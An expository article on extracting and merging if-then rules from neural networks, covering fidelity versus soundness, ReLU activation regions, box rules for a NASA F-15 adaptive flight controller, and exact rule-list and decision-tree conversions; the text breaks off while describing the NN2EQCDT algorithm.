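# Combining Rules Extracted from Neural Networks: Faithfulness and Consistency Across the Operating Envelope

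## Rules, regions and what can go wrong when they are combined

Rule extraction describes a trained neural network with if-then statements that a person can read. A network computes its outputs through layers of weighted sums, and its weights give a reader little idea of which inputs lead to which outputs. Rules can show this directly if they are true. The practice dates from the late 1980s, when Gallant extracted rules from a simple network to explain the inferences of an expert system built on it (Zhou, 2004, *Rule Extraction*). *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on such methods for feedforward networks alone, in which signals run only from input to output.

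People have wanted rules for different reasons. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, argued that trained networks might never realise their full potential without being able to explain themselves. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, adds safety as a reason. When a network helps to drive a car or manage a power grid, someone may have to certify it. Rules can help because each one covers a whole range of inputs, while running the network gives its answer at only one input at a time.

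Some methods, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call decompositional, extract rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them into rules that link inputs to outputs. "Pedagogical" methods ignore the network's interior and describe only how the output depends on the input. Either approach may produce many rules, each covering a small part of the input space. Someone then has to merge them into a description short enough to use, and that description can be false even if all the original rules were true.

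### Rules, regions and the operating envelope

In Wurm's notation, a rule is a statement $\varphi(x) \Rightarrow \psi(N(x))$, meaning that if the input $x$ satisfies the condition $\varphi$, the network's output $N(x)$ satisfies the conclusion $\psi$. The region of the rule is the set of inputs that satisfy $\varphi$. Its shape depends on the kind of rule. A propositional rule compares one input variable at a time with a constant, so comparisons joined by "and" define a box. An oblique rule allows linear inequalities across several variables, which gives the region slanted faces. The condition of an M-of-N rule holds when at least M of N listed tests succeed, for instance three of five.

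The operating envelope is the set of all inputs on which the designers intend the system to work. It is a specification rather than a data set, so it can include inputs that nobody has recorded.

A network with one input is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Take

$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

on the envelope from −1 to 3. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The output is 0 until x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1, and then falls steadily to −1 at x = 3. Suppose that an alarm sounds when $N(x)$ exceeds 0.5. That happens exactly when x lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and three rules describe the behaviour completely:

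- if x is from −1 to 0.5, no alarm;
- if x is strictly between 0.5 and 1.5, alarm;
- if x is from 1.5 to 3, no alarm.

Each of these rules is sound, meaning it is true of the network at every input in its region. An early tool for this kind of analysis was Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis, which propagates rule-like constraints through the network's layers.

Coverage is the share of the envelope, or of a sample, to which at least one rule applies. Here it is 100%; where it is lower, the uncovered part is a gap. Two rules overlap if both apply to the same input, and they conflict if their conclusions also cannot both be true for that input. Wurm gives a pair of one-variable rules with both a gap and a conflict: the output is 0 whenever x is at most 0, and the output is 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The rules conflict from −1 to 0, and neither applies at x = 2.

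A rule set is consistent if it has no conflicts. The word also has an older sense in this field, which causes some confusion. Andrews and colleagues judged extracted rules by fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. In Zhou's restatement, their consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test examples alike. This is a property of the extraction procedure, and it is independent of whether the rules conflict, since repeated training could yield the same self-contradictory rules every time or conflict-free rules that classify the examples differently on each run. Wurm instead calls a rule set consistent if there is at least one network that obeys every rule in it.

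### Fidelity and accuracy

Soundness is all or nothing, and it can be very expensive to check. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, compare the two ways of testing whether some of an input's feature values suffice for its class. Against a sample, the test takes time proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. Over the whole feature space the same test is co-NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in the worst case. So the usual measure is statistical. Fidelity is the share of a stated sample on which the rules give the network's own output. Zhou writes $X$ for the sample, $f_R$ for the rules, $f_N$ for the network and $h$ for the true answer:

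$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}[f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr_{x \in X}[f_R(x) \neq h(x)].$$

For continuous outputs an average error takes the place of the count. (Usage varies here too: *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) applies "fidelity" to agreement with the mechanism inside the model, which is a much stronger demand than matching outputs.)

The two formulas differ in one symbol, but improving one measure can worsen the other. Zhou considers adding to the sample one example that the network gets wrong. If the rules are changed to copy the network on that example, their accuracy falls, and if they are changed to give the true answer, their fidelity falls. He concludes that the field had mixed up two goals. Someone who wants a good readable classifier, and uses the network only as a means to it, should drop fidelity from the criteria. Someone who wants to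 understand the network should drop accuracy, and for that purpose rules more accurate than the network are defective because they no longer describe it. Soundness belongs with the second goal, because a sound rule describes what the network does even where the network is wrong.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained linear surrogates (simple models that imitate a network) and tested how well they matched both the network's predictions and the real data. The scores were R², the share of variance that a model accounts for. On a data set of medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the real costs. The network scored 0.87 on the real costs, and an ordinary linear regression trained without the network scored 0.78. Despite matching the network closely, the surrogate lost the network's advantage and predicted real costs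 less accurately than the ordinary regression.

The other weakness of fidelity, that it depends on the sample, matters more for combined rules. In the alarm example, the rule "alarm if and only if x exceeds 0.5" is right up to 1.5 and wrong from there to 3, which is 1.5 units out of 4, or 37.5% of the envelope. If the operators log 1,000 inputs, with 500 at or below 0.5, 450 between 0.5 and 1.5, and 50 above 1.5, the rule agrees with the network on 950 of them, so its fidelity is 95%. Both figures are correct, but the fidelity gives little weight to a part of the envelope that the system has seldom visited so far.

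Coverage depends on the sample in the same way. If an analyst deletes the third sound rule because so few logged inputs need it, the remaining two still cover 95% of the log but only 62.5% of the envelope. This issue is relevant to existing methods. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), for example, counts both disagreement and coverage over the instances of a data set.

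Eshbaugh's second experiment shows the effect on real data. He trained on houses in the middle 80% of the income distribution in a Californian data set, where the surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65. On the tenths he had left out, R² dropped to 0.289 for the lowest incomes but stayed at about 0.65 for the highest. Part of the drop may reflect how R² is calculated, since it divides the error by the variance of the network's output, which can differ in the tail. The result for the highest incomes shows that fidelity doesn't always get worse outside the training data, so it has to be measured there.

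### Activation regions

Analysts can choose any regions for their rules, but a ReLU network already divides its input space into natural ones. For a given network input, each hidden unit is either on, passing the positive value it receives through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, call the list of these states the activation pattern, and the set of all inputs that share a pattern the activation region. Within each activation region, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and the formula follows in a few lines.

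Let the network have $L$ hidden layers. Write $\chi^{(0)} = x$ for the input and $\chi^{(l)}$ for the output of hidden layer $l$. Each layer first takes weighted sums and adds a bias:

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l-1)}\chi^{(l-1)} + b^{(l-1)}.$$

Then ReLU acts on every entry of $z^{(l)}$. Within one activation region the on/off states are fixed, so ReLU does the same thing as multiplication by a fixed diagonal matrix $D^{(l)}$, with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Hence $\chi^{(l)} = D^{(l)}z^{(l)}$. Substituting one layer into the next, up to the output $W^{(L)}\chi^{(L)} + b^{(L)}$, gives $N(x) = \tilde{w}x + \tilde{b}$ with

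$$\tilde{w} = W^{(L)}D^{(L)}W^{(L-1)}D^{(L-1)}\cdots W^{(1)}D^{(1)}W^{(0)},$$

$$\tilde{b} = b^{(L)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} W^{(L)}D^{(L)}\cdots W^{(l)}D^{(l)}\,b^{(l-1)}.$$

The slope is the product of the weight matrices with the switched-off units zeroed. The constant is the sum of the layers' biases, each multiplied by the weight matrices of any layers above it, with the same units zeroed.

The alarm network has one hidden layer of two units. Its first weights are 1 and 1, its biases 0 and −1, and its output weights 1 and −2. With both units on, the slope is 1·1 + (−2)·1 = −1 and the constant is (−2)·(−1) = 2. The other patterns work out the same way:

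| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | N(x) = 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | N(x) = x |
| on | on | 1 to 3 | N(x) = 2 − x |

The fourth pattern never occurs, because no number is both below 0 and above 1. Sudjianto and colleagues observe the same thing in a toy network with two inputs and six hidden units, where only 22 of the 64 combinations of on/off states occur.

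Every input produces exactly one pattern, so activation regions never overlap and leave no gaps. Each region is convex (a straight line between two of its points stays inside it) because its only boundaries are linear inequalities. A rule set with one rule per region, each with the formula above as its conclusion, is therefore sound and consistent and covers every input. But with $d$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of $k$ units each, the number of regions can grow as fast as $k^{dL}$. That is too many rules for a person to read, so people merge them.

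### Why sound rules cannot conflict

Two sound rules about the same network $N$ do not conflict. Suppose the first rule has region $A_1$ and permits the outputs in a set $C_1$, and the second has region $A_2$ and permits the outputs in a set $C_2$. If an input $x$ lies in both regions, then $N(x)$ belongs to both $C_1$ and $C_2$ because both rules are sound, so both conclusions are true at $x$.

The proof holds only if the network is deterministic, with one output for each input, and both rules are about the same network. If the weights change between extractions, the rules describe two different functions and can contradict each other even though each is true of its own function.

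It follows that if two rules conflict at some input, at least one of them is false there, so checking for conflicts is a useful test of the rules. Wurm likewise writes that an extraction algorithm has obviously made a mistake if its rules contradict each other. Running the network once at the disputed input shows which conclusion is false, or whether both are.

Amgoud and colleagues prove a version of this for explanations of single classifications. Their coherence property requires that reasons sufficient for different classes never be compatible with the same input. Reasons that hold over the whole feature space always satisfy it, but violations can occur when reasons only have to hold on a sample, because this admits extra reasons that fail elsewhere.

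Rules that don't conflict may still be wrong. Amgoud and colleagues give the example of a classifier with two binary features that outputs 1 when the features differ and 0 when they are equal. If the sample contains only the inputs (0,0), of class 0, and (0,1), of class 1, then a second feature of 0 suffices for class 0 on that sample. We can add the mirror-image rule that a second feature of 1 gives class 1. The two rules never overlap, cover all four possible inputs and have 100% fidelity on the sample, but they are wrong on (1,0) and (1,1), which make up half of the input space.

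Checking for overlaps or gaps requires only the rules' regions, while checking for conflicts also requires their conclusions. None of these checks requires running the network, but checking soundness always requires the network.

### Three ways to combine regions

When several rules have the same or nearly the same conclusion, an analyst may want to replace them with one rule. There are three common ways to do this, and only the first is safe by itself.

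The exact union joins the regions with "or". For the alarm, this gives "if x is at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, no alarm". Every input in the union lies in one of the original regions, where the conclusion already holds, so the new rule is sound. Rules with different conclusions can be joined this way too, as long as the new conclusion permits everything the old ones did. Of the two activation regions from 0 to 3, the first has outputs between 0 and 1 and the second has outputs between −1 and 1, so "between −1 and 1" is sound for both. But a union of a thousand regions may be no easier to read than a thousand rules, and a conclusion wide enough for all of them may be too vague to be useful.

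Enclosure replaces the regions with one simple shape that contains them, often a box. The smallest interval containing both no-alarm intervals runs from −1 to 3, which is the entire envelope, including the alarm interval between them. The resulting rule, "no alarm anywhere", is false on a quarter of the envelope, where it conflicts with the sound alarm rule. If an analyst drops the alarm rule because the merged rule already covers every input, the conflict disappears but the merged rule is still wrong there. The mistake is harder to see in two dimensions. Two adjoining boxes of different heights form a stepped shape, and the box around them adds a corner that neither rule covers.

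Enclosure preserves soundness if the conclusion also holds on every input it adds, but someone has to check this against the network. The check is unnecessary for the convex hull of the regions, the smallest convex shape containing them, when all the regions lie inside a single activation region and the conclusion confines the output to an interval. The hull then stays inside the activation region, where the network is linear, and a linear function that is within an interval at two points is also within it everywhere between them. A bounding box has no such guarantee, because its corners can extend into a neighbouring activation region. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the two no-alarm intervals, because they lie on opposite sides of the peak at x = 1, where the slope changes sign.

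The third move keeps the regions and refits the conclusion. For example, suppose the network's formula is x in the activation region from 0 to 1 and 2 − x in the region from 1 to 2. The least-squares line through its output over both regions is the constant 0.5. Its average absolute error is 0.25, and it is exactly right at only two inputs, 0.5 and 1.5. It is useless as a guide to the alarm, because the fitted output never exceeds 0.5 and so the alarm never sounds. Slopes of 1 and −1 are an extreme example, and a sensible procedure, like the merging of Sudjianto and colleagues, looks for regions with similar coefficients. This reduces the error, but the merged formula is still not exact.

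Adding an error bound can make a refitted conclusion sound again. For example, "Between 0 and 2, the output is within 0.5 of 0.5" is true at every input in the region. The bound has to be the largest error over the whole region, because the average error over a sample can be small even when the error at some input is large. With a threshold like the alarm's, even a tiny error can change the decision when the output is close to 0.5.

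### Ways to settle overlaps

Merged or enlarged rules often overlap, so a system that has to produce one answer needs a way to choose it. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) surveys the usual methods. An ordered list uses the first rule that applies. Other methods present the rules as an unordered set but rank them internally by some score, or take a weighted average of the rules that apply, which is a form of voting.

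Their example concerns flight delays. One rule gives a 72% chance of delay in winter snow, and another gives 35% for evening departures from large hubs. A flight leaves a large hub at 18:30 on a snowy 20 December, so both apply. In a list with the snow rule first, the hub rule silently acquires an extra condition, "and it is not a snowy winter day", which nobody can see by reading the rule on its own. With a hidden ranking, the extra condition depends on the score and on which other rules happen to overlap. (The two percentages need not conflict in the strict sense. Each could be a true average over its own set of flights, and neither is a claim about every flight in the set.)

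None of these methods checks the network's output for the disputed input. Suppose the false rule is "if x exceeds 0.5, alarm" and the sound rule is "if x is at least 1.5, no alarm", so that they conflict from 1.5 to 3. An ordered list is right throughout that range if the sound rule comes first, and wrong throughout it otherwise. Ranking rules by score can give either result, depending on the score. Yang and van Leeuwen report that one method, DRS, ranks rules by accuracy and another, IDS, by F1 score, which balances how often a rule is right when it applies (precision) against how much of its class it covers (recall). On the log of 1,000 inputs, scored against the network's own output, the sound rule is right 50 times out of 50 and the false rule 450 times out of 500, so ranking by accuracy picks the sound rule. But the sound rule covers only 50 of the 550 no-alarm inputs, so its F1 score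 is about 0.17, compared with 0.95 for the false rule. Ranking by F1 therefore raises an alarm at x = 2, where the network's output is zero. Simple voting also gives the wrong answer there if someone adds the rule "if x exceeds 1, alarm", because two false rules then outvote the sound one.

Partitioning the inputs avoids the choice. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) describes a decision tree as splitting the input space repeatedly until every input falls into exactly one leaf. Two leaves can never apply to the same input, so a tree cannot contain a conflict, but it can still be false. A tree with a single split at 0.5 is equivalent to the rule "alarm if and only if x exceeds 0.5", and it is wrong on the same 37.5% of the envelope. The overlapping pair of rules conflicted at x = 2, and running the network once there would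 have exposed the false rule. The tree has no such conflict to prompt a check, so only a comparison with the network somewhere above 1.5 will reveal the error.

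## An adaptive flight controller: one box per region of the flight envelope

In the early 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control project flew neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The goal was a controller that could identify how the aircraft was handling and adapt when something failed, such as the actuator that moves a control surface. In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004), Darrah, Taylor and Skias tried using extracted rules to help verify one of these networks. They drew a box around the data in each region but didn't prove that the rule held throughout the box. Three of their flight rules have been published, and two of those avoid contradicting each other only by a tiny margin.

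The first version of the controller contained two kinds of network. Engineers trained one kind before flight and then froze it. It supplied baseline values for the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which describe how the forces and turning moments on an aircraft change with variables such as its angle to the airflow. The other kind, the dynamic cell structure network, kept learning in flight to account for failures. This version had completed its flight tests by the time of the paper.

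A network that learns in flight is hard to certify. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the aviation software standard DO-178B requires software to behave in service as it did in testing. Learning software is still deterministic if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs, but a controller may have to restart in mid-flight, from a different state each time. They write that it is harder to show that the learning settles on an answer fast enough and without becoming unstable. Rules cannot show that, and Darrah and colleagues wanted them for a more modest purpose, to see what the network had learned up to a given moment.

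### Voronoi cells

A dynamic cell structure network stores a list of centres, each of which is a point in the input space. When an input arrives, the network finds the nearest centre. All the inputs that are nearest to the same centre form its Voronoi cell. So an input $x$ lies in the cell of centre $w_i$ if, for every other centre $w_j$,

$$\|x - w_i\|^2 \le \|x - w_j\|^2.$$

Expanding both sides and cancelling $\|x\|^2$ leaves

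$$2(w_j - w_i)\cdot x \le \|w_j\|^2 - \|w_i\|^2,$$

which is a linear inequality in $x$. A cell is therefore convex, with flat faces that usually slant across several variables. Like activation regions, the cells cover every input and meet only at their boundaries.

The boundaries move as the network learns. After each input $v$, the nearest centre $w$ moves towards it by $\varepsilon(v - w)$, and that centre's neighbours move by another fraction. Centres are neighbours if they are linked. The network links the two centres closest to each input and lets unused links fade. It can also add new centres. Suppose a network with one input variable has centres at 0 and 2, so that the boundary is at 1. If the next input is 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the first centre moves to 0.08 and the boundary to 1.04 (ignoring the neighbour's own shift). An input of 1.02 now falls in the first cell instead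 of the second. A rule that was true before the update may be false after it, so Darrah and colleagues treat the rules as a snapshot and suggest repeating the extraction as the network changes.

### From cells to boxes

The extraction has four steps:

1. Train the network on a data set and record the nearest centre for each data point.
2. Group the points that share a nearest centre.
3. Within each group, find the smallest and largest value of every input variable.
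4. Write one rule per group. Its condition requires every input variable to lie between those two values. Its conclusion is a class or, for continuous outputs, the range of each output in the group's data.

The result is the smallest box around the data in a cell, which can include points outside the cell and miss points inside it. For example, with two input variables and centres at (0, 0) and (2, 2), the cells meet along the line where the variables add up to 2. If the data in the first cell are (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0), its box runs from 0 to 1.5 on both variables. If the data in the second cell are (1, 2) and (2, 1), its box runs from 1 to 2 on both. Both boxes contain the square from 1 to 1.5, although all of it except one corner point lies strictly inside the second cell. If the two cells have different classes, the rules conflict in that square. The boxes also leave gaps, such as the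 point (0.2, 1.9), which belongs to the second cell but is in neither box.

In *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance*, a dissertation that Darrah supervised, Elsarrar (2019) acknowledges that the boxes can overlap each other or extend into other cells. He adds that overlap is less likely when there are more variables. This makes sense because two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap on every variable. But more variables also make gaps more likely, since an input is outside a box if it is out of range on even one. Four variables are also too few to rule out overlap. In the rules Elsarrar prints for the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements, boxes 1 and 3 overlap on all four variables, which is harmless only because both rules assign the same species.

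When the outputs are continuous, a rule's conclusion can also be wrong because its range comes from recorded data, and the largest value in a sample may not be the largest in the region. In the alarm network from the previous section, the inputs 0.6, 0.8 and 1.3 give outputs of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. A rule built from these points would put the output between 0.6 and 0.8 for every input from 0.6 to 1.3, but the output at 1 is 1. If the flight rules' ranges come from the values the network was supposed to learn rather than its actual outputs, a network that learned those values imperfectly could break its rule even at a training point.

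### The test on flowers

Darrah and colleagues tested the method on the Iris data, which contain four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They split the flowers into five groups of 30, trained the network on four groups, extracted the rules and compared their answers with the network's on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served once as the test set. The overall fidelity, or rate of agreement between the rules and the network, was 82%, which means they disagreed on about 27 of the 150 flowers.

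Gaps alone could account for a lot of this. If a cell contains 40 training flowers, a new flower from the same population has at most about a 2 in 41 chance, or 5%, of being smaller or larger than all of them on a given measurement, since any of the 41 is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. With four measurements, the chance of falling outside the box can approach 20%. Darrah and colleagues don't report how many flowers fell outside every box, how many fell inside several, or what answer the rules gave in either case, so the 82% doesn't separate gaps from wrong conclusions.

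Elsarrar's later results on the same data look better, but they measure accuracy rather than agreement between the rules and the network. Over ten training runs with four cells each, the network classified 92.4% of test flowers correctly on average, and the rules 90.2%. The two must differ on at least 2.2% of the flowers, the gap between their accuracies, and can differ on at most 17.4%, which would happen if they were never wrong on the same flower. Their average agreement could therefore have been anywhere from 82.6% to 97.8%.

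### Three flight rules

The data for the flight test case came from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University. There were five networks, one for each group of derivatives. The network for pitching moments, which turn the nose up or down, had four inputs: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack (the vertical angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air) and sideslip (the sideways equivalent). Darrah and colleagues print three rules that use these inputs. The last two rows of the table give the rules' conclusions about two of the derivatives, cma and cmdc.

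| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.73926 to 0.7738 | 0.77404 to 0.78946 | 0.78455 to 0.8178 |
| Altitude | 20,271.2 to 21,233.6 | 19,860.2 to 20,264.5 | 19,205.6 to 19,999.3 |
| Angle of attack | 2.1508 to 2.4619 | 1.8323 to 2.1414 | 1.2545 to 1.8311 |
| Sideslip | −0.079409 to 0.0035506 | −0.021984 to 0.020729 | −0.20803 to 0.64913 |
| cma | 0.34593 to 0.40947 | 0.40578 to 0.47844 | 0.274 to 0.40517 |
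| cmdc | −0.0025557 to 0.0029545 | 0.0031626 to 0.0079892 | 0.0080297 to 0.016743 |

Two other outputs, cmds and cmq, have the range "0 to 0" in all three rules. Read literally, this range means the network outputs exactly zero at every input in the box, which is a strong claim to base on a finite set of points.

Boxes 1 and 2 are separated on three variables, but boxes 2 and 3 are separated only on angle of attack, where box 3 ends at 1.8311 and box 2 begins at 1.8323, a gap of 0.0012. Boxes 2 and 3 share Mach numbers from 0.78455 to 0.78946 and a band of altitude about 139 units deep (presumably feet), and the sideslip range of box 2 lies entirely inside that of box 3. The conclusions of their rules cannot both be true, because one rule puts cma at 0.40578 or more and the other at 0.40517 or less. Their ranges for cmdc are also incompatible.

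An engineer preparing these rules for a reader might well round the angle of attack to one decimal. Box 3 would then end at 1.8 and box 2 would begin there, so the rules would conflict at that angle when the other inputs are in their shared ranges. Rounding to two decimals has the same effect at 1.83. If the measured angle is also rounded to one decimal before the rules are applied, every angle from 1.75 up to 1.85 becomes 1.8 and triggers both rules. Rounding can also hide a conflict. With everything rounded to two decimals, both conclusions allow a cma of 0.41 and a cmdc of 0.01, so the rules overlap but no longer contradict each other.

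Using the unrounded angle avoids the conflict, but then neither rule covers the strip between 1.8311 and 1.8323. The network still produces an output there, because every input has a nearest centre. One of the rules that Darrah and colleagues did not print might cover the strip, but the algorithm does not guarantee it.

Rules 2 and 3 are also unlikely to both be sound as printed. If they were, cma would have to rise from at most 0.40517 to at least 0.40578 within that narrow strip at every shared combination of Mach number, altitude and sideslip. This is possible only if the location of the rise hardly depends on those three inputs. The boundary between two cells generally slants, so at least one of the rules is probably false somewhere near its edge. Running the network at a few points on either side of the strip could confirm this.

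Coverage is a bigger concern than the strip. From cell 1 to cell 3, the Mach number rises while the altitude and angle of attack fall, as they would in data from a descending, accelerating aircraft. Boxes drawn around a flight path leave out most of the space around it. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) gives limits for a later version of the F-15 controller of Mach 0.55 to 0.95, 15,000 to 35,000 feet, −4 to 12 degrees angle of attack and −5 to 5 degrees sideslip. The three printed boxes fill about one part in 90,000 of that envelope. The full rule set would fill more, and an aircraft will never fly some of the combinations, but a handful of recorded manoeuvres will not come close to covering the rest.

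Darrah and colleagues wrote that they were still investigating how to determine the rules' accuracy, which was less straightforward with flight data than it had been with the Iris data. They planned to look first at how much of the domain the rules covered and then at how the boxes differed from the true cell boundaries.

### Rules as an aid to verification

Most of the proposed uses were forms of inspection. An engineer could compare the ranges in the rules with the project's requirements document and look for cells outside the permitted limits. For example, Darrah and colleagues worried about a network whose first two centres start at zero. Mach number and altitude never reach zero in normal operation, so a rule that included zero would be worth checking.

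This check cannot find a misplaced centre, though, which requires looking at the centres themselves. Each box runs from the smallest to the largest recorded value, so if all the recorded inputs are within the limits, all the boxes are too, wherever the centres lie and even though the outermost cells are unbounded. The check makes more sense for the paper's other example, in which a simulated failure pushes the inputs beyond the expected ranges while the network is learning, because the boxes would then include those inputs.

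The printed rules are more helpful for another use, which was to check that the derivatives change smoothly from one part of the flight envelope to the next. The cma ranges of cells 2 and 3 are logically incompatible, but the gap between them is only 0.0006, which is reassuring to someone looking for sudden jumps. Small errors in the rules also matter less for this purpose. However, someone checking the rules would still miss a jump inside a cell, because each rule records only the extremes.

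They also suggested giving the rules to a model checker, a program that tests whether a formal description has a required property in every possible case. I don't think the box rules could be used this way, because a proof about the rules applies to the network only if the rules are sound.

 

### What came later

In *Rule extraction as a formal method*, Taylor and Darrah (2005) argued that rule extraction fits the basic definition of a formal method because it uses formal logic to describe a network so that people can examine it more completely. The label is generous, because the rules describe boxes drawn around data. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2005) also includes a chapter on rule extraction as a formal method. NASA commissioned the research behind the book when no standards existed for verifying systems built on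 neural networks. This work raised the technique's standing, but the box algorithm had not changed when Elsarrar printed it in 2019, with the same minimum and maximum for each variable.

The F-15 programme later moved to a different type of network, the sigma-pi network, for which Larson and colleagues describe a simpler safeguard. If any monitored quantity, such as Mach number or angle of attack, left its permitted range, the system switched back to the conventional flight control laws. This kept the network from acting outside the envelope without anyone having to describe what it had learned, but it gave no assurance about the network's behaviour inside the envelope.

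Elsarrar describes a second extraction algorithm for the same type of network that removes the mismatch between boxes and cells. Its rules agree with the trained network 100% of the time. Exact rules are possible because each cell is defined by a set of linear inequalities. But each inequality can combine Mach number, altitude and both angles, and a cell may need one for every neighbouring centre. Elsarrar says that people cannot easily understand these rules, although a computer can run them in place of a frozen network. Darrah and colleagues had warned in 2004 that an explicit description of the cells might be no easier to understand than the network's own weights.

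## Exact conversion: one rule for every linear region

Elsarrar's exact rules for the flight network were too complicated for people to use. Giving every activation region of a ReLU network its own rule avoids conflicts and gaps, but it involves the same trade-off between exactness and usability. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, but finding and storing all the regions is difficult in practice.

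### A rule list for categorical inputs

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) makes the problem finite by restricting the inputs. Every input feature must be categorical and take exactly one value at a time, so a number such as age must first be binned. The network receives a 1 for the value that applies and a 0 for each of the others, and it outputs yes or no. Hidden units may be ReLUs or sigmoids. Sigmoids switch on gradually, but the method approximates them as either on or off, so the guarantee of exactness holds only for ReLUs.

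Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The first hidden unit computes

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4\,\text{red} + \text{yellow} + \text{small} + 2\,\text{medium} + 2\,\text{big} - 5).$$

Since a tomato has exactly one colour and one size, the method can subtract the smallest weight within each feature from all of that feature's weights and add it to the constant. The result is the same function with no negative weights:

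$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3\,\text{red} + \text{medium} + \text{big} - 3).$$

The method then looks for values whose weights reach the threshold of 3. Red reaches it on its own. A rule can leave out the other features because they cannot lower the sum, so "if red, then $n_1$ = medium + big" is true for every size. A second search with the signs reversed finds the rules for when the unit is off, which in this example is whenever the tomato is yellow.

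The second hidden unit simplifies to ReLU(red + medium + big − 1), which also equals medium + big for red tomatoes and 0 for yellow ones. For the next layer, the method takes one rule from each unit, joins their conditions with "and", and combines their formulas using the layer's weights. The output is "ripe" when $n_1 + n_2 - 1$ is at least 0. This sum is 1 for medium or big red tomatoes and −1 for small or yellow ones, so the network outputs "ripe" only for red tomatoes that are medium or big.

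Some of the intermediate rules overlap. For a red, medium tomato, one of Lal and Mithal's rules for the second unit gives the unit's output as "red" and another gives it as "medium + big". Both expressions equal 1, so the rules agree, as they must if both are sound.

Joining the rules could be slow, because $p$ units with $n$ rules each have $n^p$ combinations. Lal and Mithal avoid this by making every rule list the features in the same order, starting from the first. Two rules are then compatible only if one is a prefix of the other, and sorting makes such pairs easy to find, which reduces the time to the order of $pn\log(pn)$. However, the fixed order fragments the rules. If only the last feature matters, the list still needs a separate rule for each combination of the earlier ones.

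### Full lists and shortened lists

Lal and Mithal trained networks with hidden layers of six and three units on four public data sets. The full list contains every rule for a "yes", and any input that no rule covers gets a "no". This list has 100% fidelity by construction. They also made a shorter list of only the rules that apply to at least one training example. The last two columns below give the shorter list's fidelity on all test examples and on those the network got wrong.

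| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity on network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

These input spaces are small enough to run the network on every possible input, so a table of its outputs would be just as exact. The rules are shorter than such a table, but not always by enough to help. The full income list has about seven times as many rules as the training data has distinct positive examples.

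Every rule in the short list is still sound, but the default "no" becomes false because it now also applies wherever a deleted rule gave a "yes". The number of deleted rules is a poor predictor of the loss of fidelity. On the income data, deleting 96% of the rules lowers fidelity by 0.8 percentage points, while on the car data, deleting 19 of 182 lowers it by 5.5 points.

Lal and Mithal conclude that the lists can be safely pruned. This is too optimistic for someone who wants to debug the network, because on two of the data sets the short list matches the network on only about half of the network's errors. (The percentages are rough, since they are consistent with totals of only 32 errors on the nursery data and 13 on the cars data.) On the contraception data, the short list was slightly more accurate than the network, at 65.4% against 64.7%, but it disagreed with the network on 4.1% of test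 examples. By Zhou's argument, this disagreement makes it a worse description of the network.

### A decision tree for a control policy

Binning suits a controller less well, because it may have to respond to small changes in continuous measurements. Torben Logemann and Eric Veith introduced an algorithm for continuous inputs, NN2EQCDT, in 2023. It converts a policy network, which chooses actions from observations, into an equivalent decision tree. Logemann and Veith (2024), in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, describe the procedure:

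1. Turn each unit in the first hidden layer into a test of whether its weighted sum of the inputs is positive. These tests form the top levels of the tree.
2. Follow each path to its end. The test results along the path fix which units are on, so the next layer's sums are also linear in the original inputs. Use them as the next tests.
3. Before adding a node, check whether any input can satisfy all the conditions on its path. If none can, leave out the node and everything below it.
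4. After the last hidden layer, write the region's linear formula at each leaf.
5. Remove any test that has the same result for every input that can reach it.

The check in step 3 uses linear programming, a standard way to optimise a quantity subject to linear inequalities, but only to test whether the inequalities have a solution.

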